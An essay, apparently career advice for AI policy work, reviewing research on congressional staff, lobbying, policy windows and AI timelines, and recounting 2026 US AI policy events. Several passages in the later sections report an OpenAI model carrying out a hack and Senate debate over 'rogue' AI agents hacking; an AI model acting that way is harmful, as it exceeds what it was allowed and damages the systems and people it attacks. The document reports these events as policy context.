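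They suggest that staff either leave a lasting mark on their old office or keep working with former colleagues. Kao and Ji's results count against the first explanation but fit the second reasonably well. Montgomery and Nyhan give the example of George Nethercutt, a Republican congressman who wanted to protect an area called Wild Sky. His legislative director had held senior jobs with the chair of the House Resources Committee, and Nethercutt said the chair would work with him on a bill. The pattern may not be universal, since legislators who shared staff in the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico did not consistently vote more alike.

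Of the 12,938 people who held senior or policy jobs in the personal offices of members of Congress during the years Montgomery and Nyhan studied, fewer than 50 worked for both parties. A new staffer's first job is therefore likely to determine which party's offices will hire them later.

Cases where posts disappear while the politicians stay are harder to find. In 1995, the House abolished its legislative service organisations, which had provided staff to groups of like-minded members. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* describes a comparison of those groups' leaders' records before and after the change, which found that losing staff can reduce a lawmaker's effectiveness. This is evidence that having someone in the job matters, and it fits Kao and Ji's finding that staff matter, but it doesn't show how much better a particular applicant would be than the next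 candidate.

All this evidence comes from ordinary bills, most of which die in committee. Montgomery and Nyhan think members may depend more on staff when a proposal is obscure or technical, which would help someone who understands AI. But a major AI bill would attract party leaders and company lobbyists, with whom a personal staffer would have to compete. The studies also leave out committee staff, so they provide little evidence about the job Maya wanted.

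### Whom staff listen to

Staff also pass on information, and much of what they pass on about voters is wrong. In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes asked chiefs of staff and legislative directors to guess what percentage of their constituents supported each of five policies. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018) compares their guesses with estimates from large opinion polls.

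Over 80% of the respondents called constituents' opinions or messages extremely or very important to their advice, but few could say what those opinions were. About 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, and nearly every Republican staffer overestimated it. Staff whose bosses faced close elections generally guessed no more accurately than staff whose bosses held safe seats.

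Staffers who had contact with business and conservative groups tended to misjudge their constituents' opinions more, as did staffers who disagreed with their constituents. This should worry effective altruists, whose views on AI are often unusual. Someone who enters Congress because of those views will find it easy to believe that voters share them.

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also ran two experiments within the survey. In one, some respondents saw a list of statements and others saw the same list plus a sensitive one. Everyone reported only how many statements were true of them, so the difference between the two groups' averages shows how common the sensitive item is without anyone having to admit to it. By this method, about 45% of senior staff had changed their opinion about legislation after a group gave their member a campaign contribution. In the other experiment, staff were more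 likely to treat a letter as representative of their constituents if it came from a business than if it came from ordinary constituents.

Only 101 people, 9.6% of those invited, answered the survey, so the 45% is a rough estimate. The researchers did not measure whether the mistakes changed any law, and they chose prominent issues on which Congress had recently voted. On a newer subject, staff will have heard from fewer voters and may depend more on the groups that come to see them. That makes the people who brief staffers on AI more influential, whether they work for a safety organisation or an AI company.

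### Lobbying

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington from 1999 to 2002 and found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. To avoid studying only famous battles, the researchers asked lobbyists which issue they had most recently taken to Congress (review in the APSA LSS Newsletter, 2010). They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, officials and congressional aides, and went through 20,000 lobbying reports (AlterNet, *In-Depth Study Shows that the Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block*).

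Financial resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure in lobbying, according to the publisher's description of *Lobbying and Policy Change*. The political system strongly favoured existing policy, but when policy did change, it usually changed substantially.

Money can still matter when the amount spent predicts very little about the outcome. Both sides may spend more on the issues they care about most, so that their efforts cancel out. Existing policy may also reflect what rich groups wanted in the past. According to a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, money guarantees a part in the policy debate even if it does not bring victory, and the problems of the poor were missing from the agenda altogether.

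The 60% is a useful warning to someone starting out in advocacy, but it can't be used to predict that person's own impact, because many people work on each campaign and some of the successful ones would have succeeded without any given lobbyist. The weak link between money and outcomes is better news for small groups concerned about AI. However, they would first have to get Congress to take up their issue, and the sample contained only issues that already had lobbyists.

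Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, addressed the cancelling-out problem. She collected all federal energy legislation from the 2007–2008 Congress, together with the energy industry's lobbying, and modelled it as a game in which players decide how much to spend to make a policy more or less likely. Spending had a very small effect on the chance that a policy became law, but its average return was over 130%.

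Both can be true because the stakes are so large. Suppose a company spends $1 million lobbying for a policy that would be worth $1 billion to it. A return of 130% means the company gets back $2.3 million in expected value, so the lobbying has to raise the chance of success by only 0.23 percentage points. The company could do this for its whole existence without being able to point to a law it had caused.

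80,000 Hours makes a similar case for policy careers. But an energy company knows what a policy is worth to it, while an advocate for AI safety may not know whether a rule would reduce the danger or increase it. Kang's figure is also an average, so the next dollar may earn less, and it measures gains to companies that may come at everyone else's expense. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Kang (2015) adds that lobbying may also affect which policies Congress considers and what the bills contain. Much AI policy work aims for these effects, which Kang leaves for future research.

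Lobbyists who defend existing policy may also get more for their money than those who try to change it. In 2009, Congress considered a large climate bill, the American Clean Energy and Security Act, which never became law. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that lobbying by firms that expected to lose from the bill was significantly more effective than lobbying by those that expected to gain. The study used a prediction market, in which people bet on political events, to estimate how much the bill would change each firm's value. If AI policy is similar, a company that opposes a new safety rule has an advantage over the people proposing it. Once the rule is in force, its supporters could have the advantage over anyone trying to repeal it.

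### What happens when the contact leaves

Lobbyists sell both knowledge and access, and it is usually impossible to tell which one the client is paying for. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) separates the two by examining how the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator changed when that senator left office. The lobbyists lost their connection in the Senate but knew just as much as before.

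Lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% as soon as the senator they were connected to left office, and it did not recover. The fall was larger when the senator had sat on more powerful committees. Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes the researchers as finding a sharp fall even in the few cases where a senator left unexpectedly, which makes it less likely that lobbyists and clients were both reacting to a career already in decline.

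About a quarter of these lobbyists' earning power therefore depended on somebody else's position. The other three-quarters reflects other contacts and general reputation as well as skill. Revenue is an imperfect measure of influence, because clients may pay for access that achieves nothing. Clients do seem to value access, however. D'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, in *Shadow Lobbyists*, found that a lobbying firm's revenue rises by 10 to 20% when it hires former congressional officials who do not register as lobbyists.

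Contacts are a form of career capital that can lose value suddenly. An AI policy specialist whose influence depends on one senator or one White House adviser could lose it if that person resigns or is voted out, and would be safer with contacts in several offices. Technical knowledge may hold its value better in AI than in older fields, because fewer officials have it, but nobody has measured this.

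### Whether officials use research

Policy researchers need officials to read their work and act on it. The best evidence that this can happen comes from *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which reports experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first experiment, mayors would pay to learn the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs when they heard them. They gave more weight to studies with larger samples, but didn't distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries.

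In the second experiment, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters to taxpayers are a simple and effective policy. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters, or about one extra adoption for every ten mayors informed. Because the experiment compared informed mayors with uninformed ones, it is one of the few direct measurements of counterfactual impact in this field.

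The reminder letter is also an unusually easy case. It is cheap, brings in money and faces little opposition, and a mayor can order one without asking a legislature. A rule that delays the release of an AI model has none of these advantages. The evidence for AI policy is also weaker, because researchers can't randomly assign AI laws to countries and compare how well they prevent catastrophes.

American cities did much worse at using evidence they had produced themselves. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 cities worked with a national "nudge unit" to run 73 randomised trials of small changes in how they communicated, such as the wording of a letter. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) found that the cities later adopted the tested version in only 27% of cases.

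Good results barely raised the chance that a city would adopt a change. *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* (Collins, 2024) reports that cities adopted 25% of the changes that had appeared to make things worse, which is almost the overall rate. The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial had altered a letter or message the city already sent, and cities were much less likely to continue with a change that had needed a new one.

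DellaVigna and colleagues concluded that the main cause of this pattern was inertia, because a city will more readily change the wording in a process it already runs than start a new one. The cost of postage doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since they also found it for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. Both the experts and the practitioners they asked to predict the results expected evidence to matter more than it did.

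The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because the Brazilian researchers brought a finished idea to the person with the authority to use it, whereas the American results depended on departments where it might be nobody's job to continue the work. This is a reason to choose a government office over a think tank, or at least to know who works in the office. DellaVigna and colleagues advise researchers to think about adoption while designing a trial. In AI policy, that might mean adding a new safety test to an evaluation that an agency already runs, so no one has to set up a new programme to use it.

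## How do crises and AI timelines change the value of a policy career?

Most studies of staff, lobbyists and officials cover ordinary years, when Congress ignores most proposals. But sometimes a disaster or an election makes a government willing, for a few weeks, to do things it had refused for years. People already in the right office may achieve more in those weeks than in the rest of their careers, and anyone still at university will miss the chance. So the value of a policy career depends partly on when these periods come, which for AI depends on how quickly the technology advances.

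### Problems, proposals and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of policy windows in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain, he divided policymaking into three streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem they ought to solve, often because of an accident. In the policy stream, experts and advocates work out proposals. The politics stream includes elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups. The streams mostly run separately, and a policy window is the short period in which someone can join them.

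Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, explains that officials jump quickly from one issue to the next, but a workable plan for a major change takes years or decades to develop because other people have to criticise and amend it, and those who dislike the idea need time to get used to it. By the time officials want a solution, it is too late to start developing one. Successful advocates therefore prepare a solution first and then look for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave". Cairney adds that in smaller political systems, such as regional governments, they can sometimes create the opportunity themselves.

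Milton Friedman, whose argument Ngo borrowed in 2018, held a similar view. In a 1982 preface quoted in *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023), he wrote that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change, and that people's response depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He thought his job was to keep alternatives available "until the politically impossible becomes politically inevitable".

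Friedman's claim that only a crisis produces real change is too strong, at least for small reforms. The Brazilian mayors who adopted reminder letters for taxpayers needed only a briefing. But an AI safety rule that costs powerful companies money is much more like the changes he had in mind.

### Two laws passed in a crisis

US Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill is a good example of a prepared proposal. Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959, and his bill was before Congress when thalidomide became a national scandal in 1962. Doctors in 46 countries had prescribed the sedative, which caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 children. President Kennedy signed a version of the bill that October.

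The new law strengthened the rules on safety and also made companies prove that their drugs worked. Thalidomide's main fault was that it was dangerous, so by requiring proof of effectiveness, Congress used the scandal to solve a problem that Kefauver had already identified. But his main proposals for lowering drug prices failed. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had already made a large difference without a policy window by refusing to approve thalidomide, which spared the United States most of the harm.

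Congress hastily passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which 80,000 Hours describes as a vast expansion of the government's surveillance and law enforcement powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The final version reached the House on 23 October. The House passed it the next day and the Senate the day after that, so members had very little time to study it. Justice Department officials had wanted some of these powers for years, so this law also came from existing ideas, but critics had much less chance to examine them than they had with Kefauver's.

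Useful work in a crisis includes offering a good draft and finding dangerous clauses in other people's drafts before the vote. Both require expertise, and the second usually requires a job in government.

How quickly a policy window leads to a law also varies widely. 80,000 Hours notes that Congress passed meat-safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, his 1906 novel about the meatpacking industry, but took nine years to restrict cigarette advertising after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer.

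### Enter now or train first?

A simple model shows when it is worth hurrying. The value of a policy career is roughly

chance that a decisive window opens while the person holds a relevant post × chance that the person changes the decision × value of the change

A window is decisive if governments will find it hard to reverse the choices they make during it. The chance of changing a decision is relative to what would have happened without the person, and the change can be harmful, because some people will push for bad rules.

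In this invented example, someone can either enter government now or train for five years first. Exactly one decisive window will open during their career, and q is the chance that it opens within five years. Entering now gives them a 2% chance of changing the decision, whenever the window opens. Training gives them no influence for five years and a 6% chance afterwards, so their overall chance is 6% × (1 − q). Entering now is better only if q is more than two thirds. If q is 50%, training gives a 3% chance, compared with 2% for entering now. If q is 80%, training gives only 1.2%.

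This assumes that people who enter government now are no more influential after five years there. If promotion instead raises their chance from 2% to a% by then, plan A is worth 2q + a(1 − q), and it beats plan B when q is more than (6 − a)/(8 − a).

| Chance after five years in government | Entering now is better if q is more than |
|---|---|
| 2% (no promotion) | 67% |
| 3% | 60% |
| 4% | 50% |
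| 5% | 33% |
| 6% | 0% |

The argument for training first therefore depends on how much better it prepares someone than a job would. Kao and Ji found no reliable gain from experience among congressional staff, which suggests that people can't count on getting much better at the same job. But experience can also get them a more powerful job, which may matter more.

If there are several equally important windows, the choice between the plans depends on how many come early and how many come late. With one in the first five years and one afterwards, and no promotion, plan A changes 0.04 decisions on average and plan B changes 0.06. Plan A does better only if there are more than two early windows for every late one, or more than one if promotion raises its later chance of influence to 4%. An early decision may also be worth more, for example because it creates the agency that makes all the later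 ones. If there is only one window, but an early decision is worth twice as much as a late one, plan A without promotion does better when the probability that the window comes early is above 50%, rather than 67%.

The same reasoning applies to Maya's choice between answering phones and a think-tank job. Answering phones is worth twice as much, but only if the bill is still open when she reaches the committee. If the chance of that is below 50%, she should take the think-tank job.

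Being in government when there is an opportunity to change policy may not be enough. A congressional staffer's party may be out of power then. Civil servants don't have this problem, but they have to carry out the policies of whoever wins.

### What the forecasts imply

Using the model requires an estimate of q. The natural starting point is AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. One prominent group has recently shortened its timelines greatly.

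In the AI Futures Project's November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

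Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this speedup less than a 4% chance by November. Their methods for predicting the superhuman researcher now give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several of these methods depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

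The same group's forecasts have moved a lot in a year, so it would be unwise to plan a career around the latest date alone. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes, and the large revision followed in November.

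Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They therefore want to reform institutions, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, the most neglected defence. Two of them set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

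Kapoor and colleagues are also less convinced that AI is close to automating its own development. Most tests of this use tasks where success is easy to check, and they see a growing gap between these tasks and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is a good reason to doubt the exact dates in the November forecast, but it doesn't explain away METR's estimate of how fast a leading company is actually progressing.

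Neither group gives a date for a decisive policy window, and governments may act before AI reaches a milestone, years afterwards or not at all. Suppose, for illustration, that q is 90% on the fast view and 40% on the slow one. In the example without promotion, entering now is better on the fast view (2% against 0.6%), and training is better on the slow view (3.6% against 2%). Someone who finds the two views equally likely would put q at 65%, which makes the plans almost equal (2.1% for training and 2% for entering now). A promotion that raised the 2% to 3% would then make entering now the better choice.

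If AI advances quickly, a doctorate or law degree begun in 2027 will probably finish too late. For people who expect the key decisions within three to five years, 80,000 Hours recommends short or part-time master's degrees, fellowships such as Horizon and TechCongress that quickly get people working with policymakers, and congressional jobs, which often require only a bachelor's degree and may lead to faster promotion. But Lifland and colleagues expect the superhuman researcher even sooner. If the decisive choices come at about the same time, two years of answering phones is also a long time, and so is the wait for a White House job that needs a security clearance, which can take more than a year. A junior post is then worth taking mainly if it is close to someone who will make the decisions, and people who already have useful expertise should try to use it immediately.

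On the slow view, long degrees and dull first jobs keep more of their value, because there will be many decisions, spread over many years and across more of government. Someone who followed Kapoor and colleagues' advice might learn how regulators approve medicines and try to adapt that process to AI. A year as a general AI policy fellow would not teach them how to do this. Five years of study would still mean missing whatever happens in the meantime.

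The fast forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, but Lifland and colleagues recommend an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If that happened, governments would have to spend years deciding who may train which models and how to check compliance, and the people who had spent five years training for policy work would be useful after all.

### Do warning shots open windows?

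Ngo imagined that AI would cause shocks that made governments panic and look for advice. People who worry about AI often call such a shock a warning shot, meaning a failure that does limited harm but alerts governments to a greater danger. A policy career looks much more valuable if warning shots reliably create opportunities to change policy.

*From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé 2026), a research review for the Brookings Institution, cites Thomas Birkland's finding that dramatic events do not automatically open policy windows. Their effect depends on whether the public already cares about the subject, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. The causes of an AI accident could easily be unclear if the company, the user and the victim all blame one another.

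Signé also describes later research that splits Kingdon's window in two. In the agenda window, a problem leads to a proposal or just a promise to act. In the decision window, politicians bargain over whether to adopt the proposal, and vetoes and party numbers matter. A warning shot may open the agenda window but not the decision window. Big technology companies also compete to supply the solution, so a crisis caused by AI may increase officials' demand for advice from the companies that build it.

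Public alarm may have less effect than advocates hope. Signé reports research by Schiff, who found that social media discussion of AI's economic effects influenced what Congress paid attention to, but discussion of its ethics did not. It is unclear whether the fear of losing control of AI is more like the economic concerns or the ethical ones.

After an OpenAI model carried out a hack, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 23 July). A month later, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) described an attempt by Representative Suhas Subramanyam to add rules on containing AI to an existing bill. He cited the same incident, which also involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Kingdon's account predicts, people with a new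 problem looked for a text that was already available.

In September, the Senate seemed about to act. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a safety bill, mainly because an Anthropic researcher had resigned. By that account, the resignation pushed them at least as much as the hack did. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By 29 September, the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

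Only people who were already on the staff, or whom the staff already knew and trusted, had a chance of influencing the bill in those 19 days. That was too little time for anyone to go from university to a job with a Senate committee.

Congress had plenty of proposals. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes one bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI, one that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, and one that would make large developers publish safety frameworks. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who sponsored the testing bill, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on it. But no bill had enough support. Friedman's advice is incomplete here, because politicians also have to agree on which of the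 available ideas to adopt.

The politics stream was the main obstacle. President Trump called the issue a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves, and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Senator John Barrasso, who counted votes for the Republicans, saw no proposal close to a vote and pointed to the tight schedule. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections was almost gone.

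At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley called for new AI rules, a position that Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described as at odds with much of his party and the White House. The next day, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking.

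By December the proposals had become much stronger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious ones in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas in September the House bill on safety frameworks would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. They call the change "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". They also report that a White House task force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

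It is hard to say how much of this the hack caused. A researcher's resignation, an election and new evidence about the speed of AI progress all came within a few months of it, and the Commerce Department had already used export controls against Anthropic in June. The lack of a law by early December doesn't show that the warning shot failed, since less than five months had passed since the kill-switch bill and legislation on cigarettes took nine years.

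Events so far in 2026 support a modest version of the claim. Warning shots can quickly lead to new bills and help change which ideas politicians will consider, but they don't secure the votes to pass those bills. Someone estimating q should therefore count only the periods when a government might adopt a policy, which are much rarer than the periods when AI is widely discussed.

### When governments are uninterested

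Official interest can also fall quickly. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, but by early 2025 its successor was the "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he was not there to talk about safety. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, uses this example in her Transformer essay on what to do when interest is low. Besides preparing blueprints, she recommends trying to revive interest and looking for policies that officials already have other reasons to want.

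Reviving officials' interest takes more than sending them further evidence. Cairney distinguishes uncertainty, a lack of knowledge, from ambiguity, which means that people can understand the same problem in several ways. Scientists tend to work on uncertainty, but officials rarely ask for evidence about a problem until they have accepted a particular way of seeing it. Campaigners against smoking combined medical evidence with appeals about harm to children, estimates of the economic cost, and an argument that the right to clean air outweighed the right to smoke. Advocates of AI safety could do something similar, although an emotional campaign for a badly designed rule might also succeed.

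Whittlestone's other suggestion, which is easier to act on, is to find work that serves both AI safety and a government's existing priorities. A government that cares mostly about economic growth may still pay for AI that helps develop vaccines, which would also help against an engineered pathogen. One that cares about national security may want experts who can tell it what new models can do. Almost any government has reason to prepare for AI-assisted attacks on its power grid. She insists that the shared benefit be real and that the other goal not be a pretext for AI safety.

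Hawley used a related argument for his testing bill, saying that the administration was already doing some of this work informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". The bill would actually set up a new Energy Department programme. But American cities were more likely to keep a change if it altered something they already did, so presenting the programme as a more formal version of existing work may help.

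This work also lets people build a reputation before they need one. 80,000 Hours points out that COVID-19 very quickly turned long-time biosecurity specialists into trusted advisers. They had spent years on a subject that most officials ignored, and anyone who took it up in March 2020 was probably too late to advise on the first decisions.

AI specialists' policy proposals also go out of date quickly. A rule drafted in 2024 might identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, and so miss newer models that are just as capable but took less computing power to train. Somebody has to keep revising the draft, even in years when no official has asked to see it.

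## Which governments and offices are worth joining, and under what conditions?

Government offices differ enormously in what they can do about AI. A mid-level official who helps write a rule that every AI company has to follow may have more influence than a better-informed expert in another department who writes advice that nobody has to read.

### Formal and informal power

In its guide to US AI policy, 80,000 Hours distinguishes formal from informal power. Formal power is legal authority to spend money, make rules or enforce them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, has formal power over which advanced chips companies may export, and the Federal Trade Commission can take a technology company to court. Informal power includes setting the agenda, coordinating other offices and giving advice that officials trust. The White House Office of Science and Technology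 Policy has brought agencies together to discuss how to evaluate AI. Although it did not control the agencies' budgets, it helped shape how they used them.

Formal power is easier to check than informal power because laws and budgets are public. 80,000 Hours suggests finding out who has informal power by talking to people who have worked nearby. Informal power can also shift within months. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that by mid-June, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who had designed much of President Trump's AI policy, had stepped back or were about to leave. Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, even though he did not oversee AI testing. A staffer who had spent the previous year winning Sacks's trust would have lost much of their influence, as lobbyists did when their senator left office.

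A junior employee of a powerful office has almost no formal power. They can draft a rule, but someone else signs it, so their influence depends on whether that person takes their advice.

### How the institutions compare

80,000 Hours thinks the White House is among the most promising places to work. Its roughly 2,000 staff help the president direct an executive branch of about three million people. They help set priorities, propose the federal budget and run foreign policy, and they can respond to a crisis within hours. As an example of how quickly a president can act, 80,000 Hours cites George W. Bush's order freezing the assets of suspected terrorists, signed 12 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It recommends five offices in particular, including the National Security Council and the Office of Management and Budget, for their past influence on technology policy, their formal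 and informal power, and the career capital they offer.

White House jobs are also hard to get and easy to lose. Most people who get them already have years of experience elsewhere, and political appointees often leave well before the administration ends. Staff are too far from the work to see how well a policy is being carried out, and most offices have to persuade an agency to act. Staff must also advance the president's policies even when they disagree, so someone who wants strict AI rules may spend most of the week helping the president block them.

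Federal departments have far more people and money, and spend about $200 billion a year on research and development. They also do most of the implementation work, which 80,000 Hours considers the usual bottleneck, such as settling disputes between agencies and drafting language that will hold up.

80,000 Hours advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because the people who shape implementation are mostly senior and promotion is slow. The advice does not apply to people who are already fairly senior civil servants, or who bring a lot of relevant career capital from outside, such as a machine-learning researcher who can start by designing the government's tests. 80,000 Hours thinks political appointees generally have more impact than civil servants because they set an agency's direction, but nearly all appointees need ties to the president's party.

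80,000 Hours recommends looking at the departments of Commerce, Energy, State and Defense, and at the intelligence agencies. But it has recommended few jobs at Defense because of the potential for harm.

Congress has the strongest formal powers, since only it can pass binding national laws and decide what the government spends. But it is slow, and the executive branch has been making more of the policy in recent decades. 80,000 Hours' rule of thumb is that, all else equal, Senate offices matter more than House offices, committees more than personal offices, and the majority party more than the minority. A senator is one of 100 members, while a representative is one of 435, and a single senator can hold up legislation. The majority chooses the committee chairs and decides which bills get a vote. 80,000 Hours also thinks people underrate the appropriations committees, which control the budgets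 of the agencies that work on AI.

This rule may have exceptions. Kao and Ji found that skilled staff add more under an effective Representative, so a good House office may be a better choice than a weak Senate one.

State governments move quickly largely because one party controls many of them. A large company may also follow a big state's rules everywhere, since running two versions of a product costs more. 80,000 Hours favours California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington, and says state jobs are less competitive than federal ones. But the federal government can try to undo state policy even without a new law. In December 2025, Trump signed an order intended to weaken state AI laws through lawsuits and conditions on federal funding.

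The British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and can pass the bills it wants, so a minister's adviser usually has much more influence than an ordinary MP's researcher. But the leading AI companies are mostly American, which limits what British law can make them do. The European Union has more formal power over them. Under its 2024 AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. A specialist who enforces that law has authority that American testers lack, although a company can respond by keeping a product out of Europe. Nationality often determines which government a person can work for, because most US federal jobs require American citizenship and the Commission hires mainly from member countries.

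### Two fast decisions in June 2026

The Trump administration made two decisions within ten days that show how quickly the executive branch can act on AI, and how few people may be able to influence it.

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. Under the order, developers may voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access, according to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Whoever argued for the shorter period changed national policy without a vote or public consultation.

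According to *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), the order also directed the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. They would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered". The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with companies and researchers.

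The second decision was a letter of 12 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and to stop foreign nationals from using them. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that the administration feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services might obtain the models and that people might use them for cyberattacks. Anthropic disabled access to both models. According to the Lawfare analysis, it restored access on 1 July.

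Export controls were designed for goods and know-how that cross a border, but here they also took a product away from American customers. Axios describes this as effectively a licensing regime that could extend to other companies. It also makes the order's voluntary scheme look less voluntary, because a company that declines to share a model now knows that the Commerce Department can act against it anyway.

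The episode is a strong argument for taking a job near the officials who can do such things. A good adviser to Lutnick might have improved the decision in an afternoon, whereas a Senate staffer could only ask about it later. In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) requested an explanation within 30 days of the process and standards the administration used to limit access to advanced models. The senators also wanted a public and durable framework, which the executive branch is poorly placed to provide by itself because a secretary or a successor can withdraw an order as quickly as it was issued.

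### The US testing centre

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre looks like an obvious employer for a technical expert worried about dangerous AI, because it tests models for the abilities such people fear. What happened to the centre in 2026 is the best available evidence on whether expertise is enough.

The US Department of Commerce created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Biden. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre still kept testing models, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

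Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says observers widely credit the centre with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models. But no company or federal official has a legal duty to listen to the centre. Its power was only informal, in the sense used above, and proved easy to take away.

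In April 2026, the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, but he was out within days, and accounts of why differ. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a Commerce official says the department decided "to move in a different direction" while Burns was still being hired. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites a report in The Hill that the White House pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration after refusing to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions.

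Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over the centre. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In early November, the centre still had no permanent head, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was running it alongside his own agency.

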